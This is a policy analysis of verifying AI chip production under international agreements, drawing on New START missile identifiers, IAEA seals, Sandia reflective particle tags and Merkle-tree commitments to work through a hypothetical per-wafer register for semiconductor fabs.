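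## Counting missiles and nuclear items: serial numbers, tags and seals

An inspector who read serials at SMIC's bridge would depend on marks that the inspected company could grind off and rewrite. American and Russian arms inspectors had a similar problem, because each country numbered its own missiles. Nuclear inspectors back up the serial numbers on reactor fuel with seals and cameras, and US laboratories have developed a weapons tag designed to be too hard to copy.

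### Identifiers under New START

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, limited long-range nuclear missiles, bombers and their warheads from 2011 to 2026. Its *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* required each country to use "its own technology" to put a unique identifier on every missile and heavy bomber, and to give the other country a list of the identifiers. Each country chose the size of its identifiers and could not change an identifier after applying it. The United States planned to use its bombers' existing tail numbers.

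The identifier went on the missile's first stage, where it is hard to read if the missile is inside a silo, a submarine or a closed canister. Copies therefore went on the canister and, for a deployed missile, on or near the launcher, and inspectors often read only a copy.

The 1991 START treaty identified missiles by a production number that the inspected country applied itself, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*. This rule covered only missiles for mobile launchers, which are hard to count from above because they move around.

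A New START inspection team had four hours after arriving to name the site it wanted to see. The host then had about an hour to stop missiles and other inspectable items from leaving. At a missile base, the team chose one deployed missile, counted its warheads and read its identifier from a spot the escort picked. It could also read the identifier of every non-deployed missile on the site. If it found a missile that was not on the list, or one that the list placed at another base, it could ask about that specific missile without having to count the whole arsenal.

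Each country could make 18 such visits a year, ten of them to bases with deployed weapons and eight to places such as storage depots, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Between visits, they kept the list current by notifying each other of changes. A US Department of Defense form for reporting a prototype missile, for example, has fields for the identifier, the location and the date of the change. Russia also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk, and report its arrival, so that US satellites could follow the journey.

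The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* (2021) counts 328 inspections and 21,727 notifications in the treaty's first ten years. No inspections took place after 1 April 2020. Each country was allowed 18 inspections a year, or 324 for both over nine years, so both evidently used almost their full allowance.

The same data list 1,567 launchers and bombers for the two countries in March 2021, of which 1,168 were deployed. Those figures leave out missiles in storage, which also had identifiers. For September 2012, *New Detailed Data For US Nuclear Forces Counted Under New START Treaty* (Kristensen) lists 449 deployed US land-based missiles, 321 more at maintenance and storage sites, 239 missiles aboard submarines and 141 bombers. These total 1,150 objects, not counting submarine missiles stored ashore. The US force later shrank, and *New Data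 Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty* (Kristensen, 2018) lists 399 deployed land-based missiles, 212 on submarines and 66 bombers for September 2017. Russia published less detail, but the two countries together probably had two or three thousand objects with identifiers.

### Why plain numbers were enough for missiles

Russia could have painted one identifier on two missiles. Inspectors would have noticed if they had found both at the same site, but they could have missed a second missile hidden elsewhere. The treaty's main protection was that missiles are large, come from a few known factories and need launchers that satellites can often photograph. The identifier helped to connect satellite images with the other country's declarations, and it did not have to resist copying by itself.

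A supplier serial has an advantage over a missile's identifier because the inspected fab does not assign it. A treaty could copy the Votkinsk rule by requiring wafer makers to report each shipment and its serials before it leaves the plant. But satellites can't track 25 wafers in a plastic box or see inside a fab. If a fab put cloned serials on wafers from an undeclared source, inspectors would have to discover this on the ground.

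Inspectors can work only while both governments let them in. The United States and Russia halted New START inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing US support for Ukraine, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START*. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States then withheld its own. For three years running, the US State Department reported that it could not confirm Russia's compliance with the warhead limit. According to one of those reports, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026), Russia may have exceeded the limit by a small number of warheads during parts of 2024. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

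The federation considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will tour each other's territory soon, and suggests monitoring launchers and bombers by satellite instead. Satellites could not replace inspectors in counting wafers. If a government expelled the inspectors, they would have only the shipping records of wafer makers in other countries and any data the fab's machines still sent out.

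### Reactor fuel, seals and cameras

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. At power stations, its inspectors rely on item accounting, which means checking each fuel assembly's serial number against the operator's list. They can't simply compare the weight of uranium going in and out, because the reactor consumes uranium and produces plutonium.

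A correct serial number doesn't prove that an object is fuel, because an operator could remove a used assembly from a storage pond and leave a dummy with the same number in its place. Inspectors therefore look for Cerenkov light, a glow that radiation from used fuel produces in the surrounding water. Nuclear Engineering International describes a viewing device that filters out most visible light and amplifies the ultraviolet. The water next to the fuel rods looks bright from directly above, and this pattern distinguishes used fuel from a dummy.

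For wafers, the comparable test depends on the stage of production. An inspector can compare a blank wafer's thickness with the supplier's measurement, or use a microscope to check whether the circuits on a finished wafer match the design in the fab's records. Without such a test, a fab could record a declared wafer as phone processors but print AI chips on it, and the serial number would still be correct.

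Inspectors also need to know what happened while they were away. The IAEA's glossary, as quoted by the reactor company GE Vernova, defines containment as physical barriers, such as the walls of a storage room or a transport flask, that prevent undetected access to an item. Seals or cameras cover the openings, and inspectors periodically examine the barrier. If the seal is unbroken and the walls are sound, the items inside should be the ones inspectors counted last time, an assurance the agency calls continuity of knowledge.

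Seals work best on items that are rarely moved. Used nuclear fuel can stay in one place for years, but a fab would have to break and replace a seal at almost every production step. A better option for a treaty body could be to seal the stock of blank wafers and put cameras where wafers enter and leave the building. Those cameras would reveal much less about the fab's processes than cameras on the production floor.

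The number of sites would be manageable. The IAEA covers more than 1,300 facilities and other locations with a core group of about 275 inspectors who regularly travel. SEMI tracks 424 fabs and lines for 300 mm wafers. The IAEA carried out 3,011 inspections in one year and spent 13,612 days in the field, or about four and a half days per inspection, according to the American Nuclear Society. Visiting all 424 fabs and lines every month would mean about 5,100 visits a year. Inspectors under a treaty on AI chips could visit the few plants with the most advanced processes more often and the rest less. They could also use remote monitoring, which the IAEA had at 137 facilities by the same figures.

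### A tag made of random flakes

During the START negotiations, the United States wanted an identifier that the Soviet Union could not copy or move to another missile, so Sandia National Laboratories developed the reflective particle tag. Tolk (1992), in *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components*, describes the tag as a clear plastic containing flakes of micaceous hematite, a shiny iron oxide. An inspector paints the mixture onto the item and lets it harden.

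When a small lamp shines on the tag, only the flakes at the right angle reflect light into the camera, so the picture looks like a starry sky. Moving the lamp lights up different flakes. The original reader took pictures from 20 lamp positions, according to *Tagging RDT&E* (Hill, Dreasei and McCann, 1994), a report by the contractor BDM for the US Defense Nuclear Agency. A forger would have to reproduce both the positions and the tilts of thousands of flakes.

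At the next inspection, the reader must be within about a millimetre of its first position. Software separates the reflections from the background, aligns the new picture with the old one and subtracts one from the other. The less light remains, the better the match. Tolk reports that experienced people could reliably match instant prints of the same tag but would miss a careful forgery in which a few reflections had moved slightly.

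Tolk also sets out four principles from Don Bauder, who started the work at Sandia:

- Anyone with the same technology can duplicate a pattern made to a specified design.
- Any surface feature can be copied, at least at the magnifications practical for field use.
- The same is true of any two-dimensional pattern, however complicated.
- The hardest pattern to copy is a multidimensional one that a random process produced.

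A T7 symbol is a two-dimensional surface pattern made to a published design, so the first three principles all apply to it. The irregularities in its individual dots come closer to the fourth.

The tag did well in tests at the time, according to its developers. Tolk says it had been through extensive adversarial analysis and that nobody had demonstrated a practical way to copy a properly designed one, but the paper does not describe the attacks. Hill and colleagues report that testers at the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory had attacked a related loop seal, which also contained reflective particles, but had not managed to open it undetected. The US teams field-tested the original tag in November 1990 and an improved version in April 1992. They considered the second easier to apply and harder to tamper with, which implies that the first had some weakness.

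Neither START nor New START adopted the tag, and it has apparently never been used to identify a weapon under any treaty. The United States showed it to the Soviet delegation in 1989, before it was ready for production. BDM's contract, which also covered other tags and seals, grew from $3.9 million to a ceiling of $11 million. It produced ten industrial prototypes of the reading system, which the Defense Nuclear Agency put into storage in working order.

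Sandia later returned to the idea, and Merkle, Horak and colleagues (2010), in *Automated Reflective Particle Tag System for Physical Authentication*, tried a new reader 1,543 times on three tags. The system worked in 86 percent of the trials and recognised the tag in all of those. Most of the failures happened because the software couldn't read the printed label beside the particles. This happened in roughly 10 percent of all trials, more often than the particles themselves caused a failure.

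These results show that a genuine tag is easy to recognise, but they provide little evidence about forgeries, since the test used only three tags, all genuine. BDM set the thresholds of its own reader so that fewer than one comparison in a million should wrongly reject a genuine tag, and fewer than one in a million should accept a different one. About 1,300 trials without an error can't confirm a rate that low, because the true rate of wrongful rejection could still be as high as about 1 in 400.

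### Fingerprints in silicon

Painting such a tag on a wafer would ruin it, so a wafer's fingerprint would have to come from the silicon itself. The flakes that Merkle and colleagues used averaged 177 micrometres across, and one flake contains about 10¹⁷ iron atoms, more than 10,000 times the total metal that Pure Wafer's cleanliness limit allows on one face of a reclaimed 300 mm wafer. The tag's plastic also decomposes above 400 °C, well below the temperatures in many fab furnaces.

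Tolk considers a random pattern inside the material to be the most secure kind of identifier, because nobody can move it to another object. Silicon wafers have few such patterns, because their makers try to grow crystals without defects and polish away most of the surface irregularities that an inspector could use. The exact variation in thickness across the wafer or the strain around deep laser dots might work, but both change as the fab or a reclaimer processes the wafer.

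The laser dots are the easiest place to look for identifying differences. Each has a slightly different outline, depth and rim because the silicon melted and solidified a little differently. The supplier would have to photograph the dots after the final polish, since etching and polishing reshape them. An inspector at the fab could then photograph them again and compare the two images.

The US weapons programme tested two similar ideas. One used a microscope and video camera to compare the fine structure of printed labels. Hill and colleagues thought it might be useful for inventories but objected that inspectors had to judge subtle differences by eye. The other used ultrasound to record the random internal structure of missile casings. It very rarely mistook one sample for another, but it too often failed to recognise a sample it had scanned before, mainly because the scanner had to return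 to almost exactly the same position. A wafer reader could align itself to the T7 symbol's border, which should reduce that problem.

Changes to the dots during production would be harder to deal with. For example, suppose a camera measures 100 features of the dots, each with two possible values, and the values on different wafers are as unrelated as coin tosses. Two different wafers would then differ in about 50 features. If noise changes 10 percent of the features between two readings of the same wafer, those readings would differ in about 10. An inspector who accepts up to 24 differences as a match would reject a genuine wafer about once in 77,000 comparisons and accept a wrong one about once in 11 million.

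If films, etching and polishing raised the share of changed features to 25 percent, the same rule would reject more than half of all genuine wafers. Accepting up to 34 differences would reduce wrongful rejections to about 2 percent, but about one wrong wafer in 1,100 would then pass. With real dots, the error rates would probably be higher, because a laser repeats some irregularities on every wafer and the features would not be independent.

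The fingerprint is therefore most useful between the supplier and the wafer start, while the back of the wafer is still clean. Inspectors could detect a cloned serial there, because the string K7Q20431WAB5 would match the supplier's record but the shapes of the dots would not. Between the wafer start and backgrinding, inspectors could take new reference images at intervals, as long as they controlled the camera.

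Inspectors would also find it easier to check a stated serial than to recover one that has been replaced. To check K7Q20431WAB5, they compare one wafer with one record. If somebody has ground off that mark and written another, inspectors would have to search all the records for the wafer's original identity, without any dots from the old mark to search with. Even if they had a fingerprint from elsewhere on the wafer, an error rate of 1 in 11 million per comparison would produce a false match in about half of all searches through a month's 8 million new wafers.

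Given Bauder's second principle, a forger with enough money could presumably copy some of the irregularities. Tolk advises designers to ask how much an adversary would spend on each copy, which could be several million dollars for some systems. Nobody would spend that on one wafer, even one that yields 65 large dies. A fingerprint that can be copied could therefore still be useful, as long as each forgery costs more than getting an undeclared wafer some other way.

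Finished chips contain much more random detail than blank wafers. SEMI's *Stopping Counterfeits with Physics* (2026) summarises a talk by Bertrand Cambou of the firm High Entropy Security on using small manufacturing differences to identify individual chips. Some chips already have circuits, known as physical unclonable functions, whose output depends on those differences. Cambou warned that attackers can sometimes copy or approximate common versions, including those based on memory cells. The proposed remedy is to measure a chip repeatedly and use AI to check that its readings drift the way a real device's would. The summary gives no error rates.

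Such a fingerprint exists only once the fab has made the circuits, so it can't protect deliveries of blank wafers, but it could help inspectors check finished chips. If they recorded some dies' fingerprints at wafer test, before backgrinding removed the wafer's supplier serial, they could link those dies to that serial. A chip from an undeclared wafer might carry a copy of a genuine die ID, but its fingerprint should differ.

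### Sealing the shipping box

A simpler option for a treaty body is to seal the boxes that suppliers ship wafers in. A machine at the wafer maker's plant could read the 25 serials as the wafers go into a box, and an inspector could then fit a treaty seal. If the seal and the box are intact when they reach the fab, the wafers inside are the ones the machine read, not copies swapped in on the way.

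Hill and colleagues tested several seals that suggest what might work:

| Seal | How it shows tampering | Problem in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Adhesive tape with reflective particles | The tape tears or its layers separate, and the particles identify it | Pictures matched less well in the cold, or if the reference came from before application |
| Loop with a clear joint block | The loop shows cuts and splices, and particles in the block identify it | An inspector has to see and touch the whole loop |
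| Reusable electronic loop | Light pulses run through a fibre several times a second, and the seal records any interruption | One seal corroded after rain and salt-fog tests, and one type of battery failed early |

The IAEA was already using the electronic loop seal at the time. It would suit wafer boxes because a fab could send the seals back for reuse, and dry storage rooms have no salt fog. An inspector could also use the recorded interruption to determine when someone opened the box.

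A seal on the lid does not protect the rest of the box. Somebody could cut through the plastic below the lid, take out the wafers and repair the hole, or slip the seal's loop off and move it to a similar box if the loop was loose enough. Inspectors would therefore have to examine the boxes too, and could put a reflective particle tag on each one. The tag's iron flakes would do less harm on a box than on a wafer, but the tag would still have to stay outside the cleanest areas.

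Fabs sometimes open boxes before they need the wafers, for example to check a delivery. They would need a way to reseal the boxes, or a room with a camera for such checks. If a sorter under the inspectors' control read the serials when the fab moved the wafers into its own carriers, the inspectors could link each wafer in the sealed box directly to its production lot.

The seals would not detect wafers delivered in unsealed boxes. A wafer maker could pack 500 extra wafers in ordinary boxes and deliver them at night. To catch this, a treaty would have to ban wafers in unsealed boxes from the fab and require monitoring of its loading docks, including deliveries of reclaimed test wafers.

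### Thousands of missiles, millions of wafers

The number of objects separates wafers most clearly from the weapons and fuel for which these methods were designed:

| What was counted | Number |
|---|---|
| New START launchers and bombers, both countries, March 2021 | 1,567 |
| New START notifications in ten years | 21,727 |
| Seals that IAEA inspectors verified in 2021 | About 27,900 |
| Boxes needed for one month's new 300 mm wafers | About 320,000 |
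| New 300 mm wafers in one month | A little over 8 million |

Wafer makers ship about three 300 mm wafers a second. If each wafer produced one notification, the number of notifications would match New START's ten-year total in about two hours. Sealing every box of wafers would mean handling eleven times as many seals each month as the IAEA verified in all of 2021. Even a single fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month would receive about 48,000 boxes a year.

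Machines could read the serials. At the speed Bailey and Clark reported, a month's worldwide supply would take about 8,000 hours of sorter time, or eleven sorters running day and night. The sorters would have to be spread over many fabs, but fabs already own such machines. Investigating mismatches would take far more labour. Under New START, one missile in the wrong place could occupy two governments. If one wafer serial in 1,000 failed to match its record for an innocent reason, inspectors would have 8,000 cases a month.

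US planners faced a smaller version of this problem with the treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and other conventional weapons. In studies from 1991 that Hill and colleagues summarise, BDM concluded that tagging a large share of the equipment in active units was impractical and probably impossible to negotiate. It recommended using manufacturers' serial numbers to track most equipment when a country destroyed or converted it, and reserving tags for attack helicopters and combat aircraft. It also recommended giving visiting inspectors working registers of serial numbers. Under a similar rule for wafers, the fab would report each serial number when it scraps the wafer or sends it for backgrinding, and would give arriving inspectors a list of every wafer still in the building.

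## AI agreement proposals: chip records, fab inspection and the place of wafers

Researchers who design AI agreements also want to use serial numbers, but almost always those of finished chips. Their proposals cover a chip's path from the fab to the data centre in some detail but contain little about the blank wafer it came from.

### Registers of finished chips

The idea of a treaty register for AI chips goes back to two papers from 2023. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, looked for a way to verify compliance with rules on training large AI models. Inspectors would examine a random sample of a company's AI chips, each of which would store traces of the work it had done. The sample would miss any chips the inspectors didn't know about, so Shavit also proposed a directory listing the owner of every AI chip.

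A group of governments would build the directory, starting at the fabs. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make chips at 14 nanometres or finer, and inspectors could count their output, for example by filming key machines around the clock. Finished wafers go to cutting and packaging plants, which are more numerous. Each company would have to account for the wafers or dies it held, and the last holder would be responsible for any that went missing. When a chip reached its final owner, its built-in ID would go into the directory under that owner's name. Owners would report resales and damage, and inspectors would check the entries whenever they sampled chips.

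Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes a possible agreement in which each state would report to an international body the location, specifications and unique identifiers of its advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them. Chips would be allowed only in declared kinds of places, such as data centres and storage sites, or in transit for a limited time. Baker offers this to illustrate what inspectors could verify with methods borrowed from arms control, not as a policy recommendation.

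### What later proposals ask of fabs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that favours an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, published *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Scher and Thiergart assume that a cheating state might spend billions of dollars on evading inspectors, but they still expect tracking chips to work better than searching for hidden data centres. Companies in the chip supply chain would register their main plants and document every transfer and storage of components. Inspectors would use cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits to check that a fab had the capacity it claimed and was not making or shipping anything unauthorised.

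*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty, written by MIRI researchers, that the United States and China would lead. Article V gives each state 120 days to submit a register of its AI chip clusters, with serial numbers where available, and requires an update at least every 90 days. A state must announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead. Broken chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, which stops an owner from writing off working chips as scrap.

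Article VI of the draft covers production. Monitoring starts with the fabrication of processor and memory dies and continues through testing and packaging until the chips are in a declared cluster. A plant that inspectors can't monitor has to stop making AI chips. The United States and China may also jointly cap annual production, so that no state can build up a stock of chips, leave the treaty and race ahead.

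*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features inside AI chips, and two use devices outside the chips that record network traffic or measurements such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. One goal is to establish that nobody has a large hidden collection of chips. Chips that block forbidden work would make such a collection less dangerous, but inspectors would still have to find the fabs, because a secret fab could make chips without that feature.

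In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) study how an attacker could compromise a chip during design or manufacture. They conclude that no single countermeasure is enough and recommend the strictest checks for the most critical chips. They also suggest neutral verification authorities and ways of sharing data that protect companies' secrets. They focus on hardware integrity rather than the number of chips made, but a neutral authority could also hold wafer records.

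### Where wafers come in

Two more papers mention blank wafers directly. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists them among the materials that governments could keep from a chipmaker. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by how ready they are for use, and includes high-purity wafers in its mechanism for controlling supplies to fabs.

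| Proposal | Role of wafers |
|---|---|
| Shavit | Companies track finished wafers on the way from the fab to packaging |
| Baker | None in the reporting duties, which cover chips and chipmaking machines |
| Scher and Thiergart | None specified, though fab inspections include inventory audits |
| Scher and colleagues | None in the production article, though it covers "key inputs" |
| Baker and colleagues | None in the outline of the six layers |
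| Ilhan and colleagues | None in the abstract |
| Barnett and colleagues | Governments restrict the supply of blank wafers |
| Ansari | Governments restrict the supply of blank wafers |

None of these passages uses a count of wafer starts or a supplier serial. Shavit's comes closest, but its chain of custody begins when a wafer leaves the fab. By then, backgrinding may already have removed the supplier serial.

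To cut off a chipmaker's wafers, an export authority needs a list of forbidden buyers, but it doesn't need to know what an approved buyer did with each wafer. Per-wafer accounting also wouldn't matter much under the complete halt to AI chip production that Barnett and colleagues consider. If a fab has shut down, satellite images and electricity use can show that it is idle, and any delivery of wafers would be suspicious.

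The draft treaty offers more scope for wafer accounting. Its commentary gives lithography machines as an example of a key input, but the term could easily include wafers, and the treaty leaves monitoring methods to an unwritten annex. A count of wafer starts would also be most useful for a limit such as a cap on annual production.

Customs data could provide a rough count without a new treaty. Ansari describes research that uses trade records for integrated circuits and related equipment to find routes around export controls. Doped silicon wafers have their own customs heading, 3818, so a similar analysis could cover them. It would give quantities and values by country, but not serial numbers or the fabs that received the wafers.

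### A public fingerprint for TSMC's chip records

Every register depends on somebody's production records, which an insider or a government might later change. Cankaya proposes a cheap safeguard for the die IDs that TSMC writes into its chips. TSMC would keep the list of IDs secret but publish a short number computed from it, so that others could detect any later change to the list.

The number comes from a hash function, which turns text of any length into a number of fixed size, commonly 256 bits. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing even one character gives an entirely different one. There is no known practical way to find a second text with the same hash. A Merkle tree combines the hashes of many entries into one. Take four dies from wafer 7 of the invented lot P4M218:

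- A: P4M218, wafer 7, column 5, row 3
- B: P4M218, wafer 7, column 5, row 4
- C: P4M218, wafer 7, column 6, row 3
- D: P4M218, wafer 7, column 6, row 4

TSMC first hashes each entry to get a, b, c and d. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes them again:

p = H(a, b)

q = H(c, d)

root = H(p, q)

TSMC publishes only the root. Suppose an employee who is helping smugglers later changes C from wafer 7 to wafer 8. That changes c, which changes q, which changes the root. Anyone who recomputes the tree from the altered list gets a root that doesn't match the published one.

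TSMC can also prove that C was on the list without showing the other entries. It gives an inspector C, d and p. The inspector hashes C to get c, combines c with d to get q, and combines p with q to get the root. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof, so a list of a million entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

The inspector now has d and could use it to work out D, because a die ID of the 45-bit kind sketched earlier has only about 35 trillion possible values. A computer that tries 10 billion values a second would find D within an hour. TSMC can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it and revealing that number only when it reveals the entry. Cankaya says that the entries can stay private but doesn't discuss this step.

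### What publication proves

A published root proves that a particular list existed on the day of publication, so inspectors can tell if TSMC later shows them a different one. Cankaya wants TSMC to start publishing roots now because a root published before a dispute is more credible than one published during it. The post cites a case from August 2025, when Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of process secrets. Investigators found that they had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images on company screens. People who can read secret files can't necessarily edit production records, but the case shows that TSMC can't rule out disloyal insiders.

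The root doesn't prove that the list was complete or correct. If TSMC makes a fifth die, E, and leaves it out, the tree for A to D is still valid. Cankaya considers this objection in a footnote and finds it contrived, because TSMC would have had to make unregistered chips without anyone noticing, before governments had much reason to want them. That is a good argument for chips from past years, but a much weaker one for chips made after a treaty takes effect, when a government would have an obvious reason to keep some off the list.

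Outsiders would also have trouble spotting omissions. Cankaya compares the scheme to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. Website owners can search those logs for certificates they never requested. TSMC's list would not be public, and even the number of chips in each batch would be secret. Buyers could ask TSMC to prove that their chips are on the list, but the buyer of a secretly made chip is unlikely to ask.

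### An extension to wafer suppliers

The same method could protect wafer makers' delivery records. The following scheme is an extension of the idea, since Cankaya covers only die IDs and none of the other proposals described here applies such a commitment to wafers.

Each wafer maker would commit to its own list. After the final inspection it would create an entry for every wafer, which might look like this:

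K7Q20431WAB5, 3 March, box 88214, Fab North, 776 µm, random number

At the end of each day, before the boxes left the plant, the maker would build a tree from that day's entries and publish the root. This would commit the maker to its delivery list before the fab reported which wafers it had started. If the maker published afterwards, the two companies could adjust the list to match the fab's report.

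A supplier that ships 2 million wafers a month has about 67,000 entries a day, and a proof for one of them takes 17 hashes, which is a negligible amount of computation. Most of the work would be keeping the records for years and answering inspectors' questions.

The public would see one number per supplier per day. Customers' names, delivery sites and quantities would stay confidential, which matters to suppliers because competitors could use them to work out a fab's expansion plans. Treaty inspectors would need the number of wafers sent to each fab as well as the root. Otherwise a dishonest supplier could add a few hundred spare serials to its list, and the fab could later put them on undeclared wafers. If inspectors know the total, the fab has to account for the spare serials too.

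An inspector at the fab could take a wafer from a running lot, read the serial K7Q20431WAB5 on its back and send it to the supplier. The supplier would return the full entry and the 17 hashes, from which the inspector would compute the root and compare it with the published one. A match would show that the supplier had listed that serial before shipping. The inspector could then check whether the fab in the entry was the one being inspected. A different fab might mean a resale, a diverted wafer or a cloned serial. Comparing the wafer's thickness with the recorded value could also expose some clones at the start of production.

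The supplier might answer that it had no entry for K7Q20431WAB5. To prove this without revealing the whole list, it could sort the entries by serial before building the tree, then show the two adjacent entries that the serial would fall between. The inspector would have to check separately that the list was in order. It would be simpler to let a few inspectors with security clearance see the full list, as Cankaya suggests for die IDs.

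Inspectors could also pick an entry from the list at random, such as entry 41,007, and ask the fab what happened to that wafer. The supplier couldn't swap in a more convenient entry, because each position in the tree has its own path from the root. In the four-die example, only C is reached by going right and then left.

Wafer makers wouldn't have to wait for a treaty. They could commit today to the delivery records they still have from earlier years.

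Like TSMC, a wafer maker could leave wafers out of the tree. The tree wouldn't reveal the omission, but an inspector could detect it by finding an unlisted wafer at the fab. The scheme therefore depends on inspectors' access to wafers in production, and it fails if the supplier omits wafers and the fab keeps them away from inspectors.

### Would wafer records add anything?

One argument against wafer records is that few fabs make cutting-edge AI chips. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20. Inspectors could stay at those plants permanently, count the finished wafers as they leave and record the die IDs. They could also monitor high-bandwidth memory, which a fab secretly making AI processors would usually need and which, according to Scher and colleagues, two or three companies dominate. A worldwide register of blank wafers, by contrast, would mostly contain silicon for phones, cars and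 ordinary computers.

Nuclear inspectors have also managed without full accounts of the raw material. Baker explains that the standard safeguards agreements do not cover uranium mines and mills. States that accept additional inspections report where their mines and mills are and let inspectors visit, but don't have to keep detailed accounts of them. Even so, Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a safeguarded facility.

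The same history also gives a reason to keep wafer records, because the older nuclear safeguards repeatedly missed secret facilities. Baker notes that full accounts of the uranium leaving a state's mines might help inspectors draw conclusions about such sites, but that international flows may be hard to track. New wafers should be easier to track, since they have serial numbers and about three-quarters of them come from five companies. A hidden fab that started 10,000 wafers a month would use about 0.1 percent of world shipments, far too little to notice in the total, but a list of deliveries could still reveal it by including an address that no inspector had visited.

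At declared fabs, the supplier's list would be the only record that the fab doesn't produce itself. The fab produces the lot records, the die IDs and the figures for scrapped wafers, and TSMC would also compute Cankaya's fingerprint from its own data. If the fab omitted a wafer from all of these records, they would still agree with one another.

Even small omissions from wafer records could matter. Scher and colleagues use Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip with a die of roughly 800 square millimetres, as their unit of computing power. They think a data centre with 10,000 H100s would be relatively easy to find, but are unsure about one with 1,000. At 65 dies per wafer, 1,000 chips need about 16 wafers if every die works and 31 if half of them do. That is roughly one production lot, so a monthly total would not reveal that the wafers were missing, but a list of individual wafers could.

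The two governments may disagree about how independent the list is. American officials would probably trust the five largest suppliers' records of deliveries to a Chinese fab. Chinese officials might be less willing to trust their records of deliveries to TSMC, because all five suppliers are based in places with close ties to the United States. A Chinese fab could also buy from a Chinese wafer maker such as Zing Semiconductor, and the outside check would then be weakest for the fabs that American officials would most want to check.

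The usefulness of a supplier's list also depends on what inspectors may do inside the fab. If they run their own cameras and counters at every exit, the list mainly helps them find out why a number is wrong. If they must rely on the fab's database, the list may be their only production figure from outside the company. A treaty body could first try using suppliers' lists at the two or three plants that make most AI processors, where the lists would be much shorter than a register of the world's wafers.

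## A per-wafer register worked through with numbers

A supplier's list of wafers delivered to a single plant could be expanded into a wafer register, a database that shows what became of each wafer. No treaty has such a register, so the fab, stock and records in this example are hypothetical. The fab starts 50,000 wafers a month. Sohail (2026), in *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers*, puts TSMC's output on its 3-nanometre process at up to 175,000 a month, so the example fab is a little over a quarter of that size.

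The fab would have to report what it did with each wafer after delivery, because the delivery list alone would not show how many were still on site. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) covers a similar problem with finished chips. US officials could compare a company's stock with its licence applications and export filings, but those give the total shipped over time, not the number on site today.

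### Entries for one wafer

The invented wafer K7Q20431WAB5 might have these entries:

| Event | Who reports it | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Shipment | Supplier | 3 March, box 88214, to Fab North, 776 µm thick |
| Receipt | Fab | 9 March, box 88214 |
| Start | Fab | 2 April, lot P4M218, wafer 7 |
| Dispatch | Fab | 6 July, front mark P4M218-07C3 |
| Arrival | Packaging contractor | 8 July, front mark P4M218-07C3 |

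Other wafers would have an entry for scrap, test use, reclaim or return to the supplier. The register would also need an entry for transfers between fabs. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC is moving some process layers to other fabs to free capacity on its 3-nanometre lines. Without a transfer entry, a wafer moved this way would appear missing from one fab and undeclared at the other.

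Every serial would have exactly one current status. The fab could correct a mistake by adding a dated entry, but it could not delete the old one. Each entry would show whether a machine had read the serial or the fab's software had inferred it from the wafer's slot.

The last reading must happen before backgrinding removes the serial. The IAEA's safeguards glossary describes a type of monitoring system that could serve as a model. The system compares a nuclear operator's declarations with data from the agency's own equipment. If the two match, it clears the operator to take a step that is often irreversible, such as welding a canister of used fuel shut. At the fab, a reader under the inspectors' control could likewise release each wafer for grinding only if its serial matched the register.

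### One month's balance

For new wafers in the stockroom, the balance is

closing stock = opening stock + receipts − starts − scrap − test use − returns

On Sato's figures, test wafers make up a fifth of the wafers entering a line, and four-fifths of those are reclaimed ones. A fab with 50,000 production starts would therefore use about 12,500 test wafers a month, 2,500 of them new. The other quantities in this table are assumptions:

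| | Wafers |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 60,000 |
| Receipts | +53,000 |
| Starts | −50,000 |
| Scrap before the start | −100 |
| Test use | −2,500 |
| Returns to the supplier | −200 |
| **Closing stock** | **60,200** |

Reclaimed wafers belong in a separate account. If the fab put them back into this one, it would count the same wafer as a receipt twice.

Wafers in production also need their own account. If 50,000 wafers enter each month and production takes three months, about 150,000 are in production at any time. If 1,000 break or fail during the month and 49,000 leave for packaging, the total stays at 150,000.

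Suppose an inspector counts 59,700 wafers in the stockroom, 500 too few. The fab and the inspector can use the register to list the missing wafers and look up where a machine last read each one.

According to the IAEA glossary, a cheat at a nuclear plant that handles bulk material can remove some, record the removal correctly and hope that the loss looks like measurement error. This wouldn't work with wafers, because a fab can count them exactly and the number unaccounted for should be zero. To hide a missing wafer, the fab would have to make a false entry about it.

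### Wafers needed for 100,000 accelerators

Inspectors need to know how many AI chips a given number of missing wafers could produce. If each wafer holds 60 large dies and 70 percent of them work, a wafer yields 42 good dies. Making 100,000 good dies then takes about 2,400 wafers.

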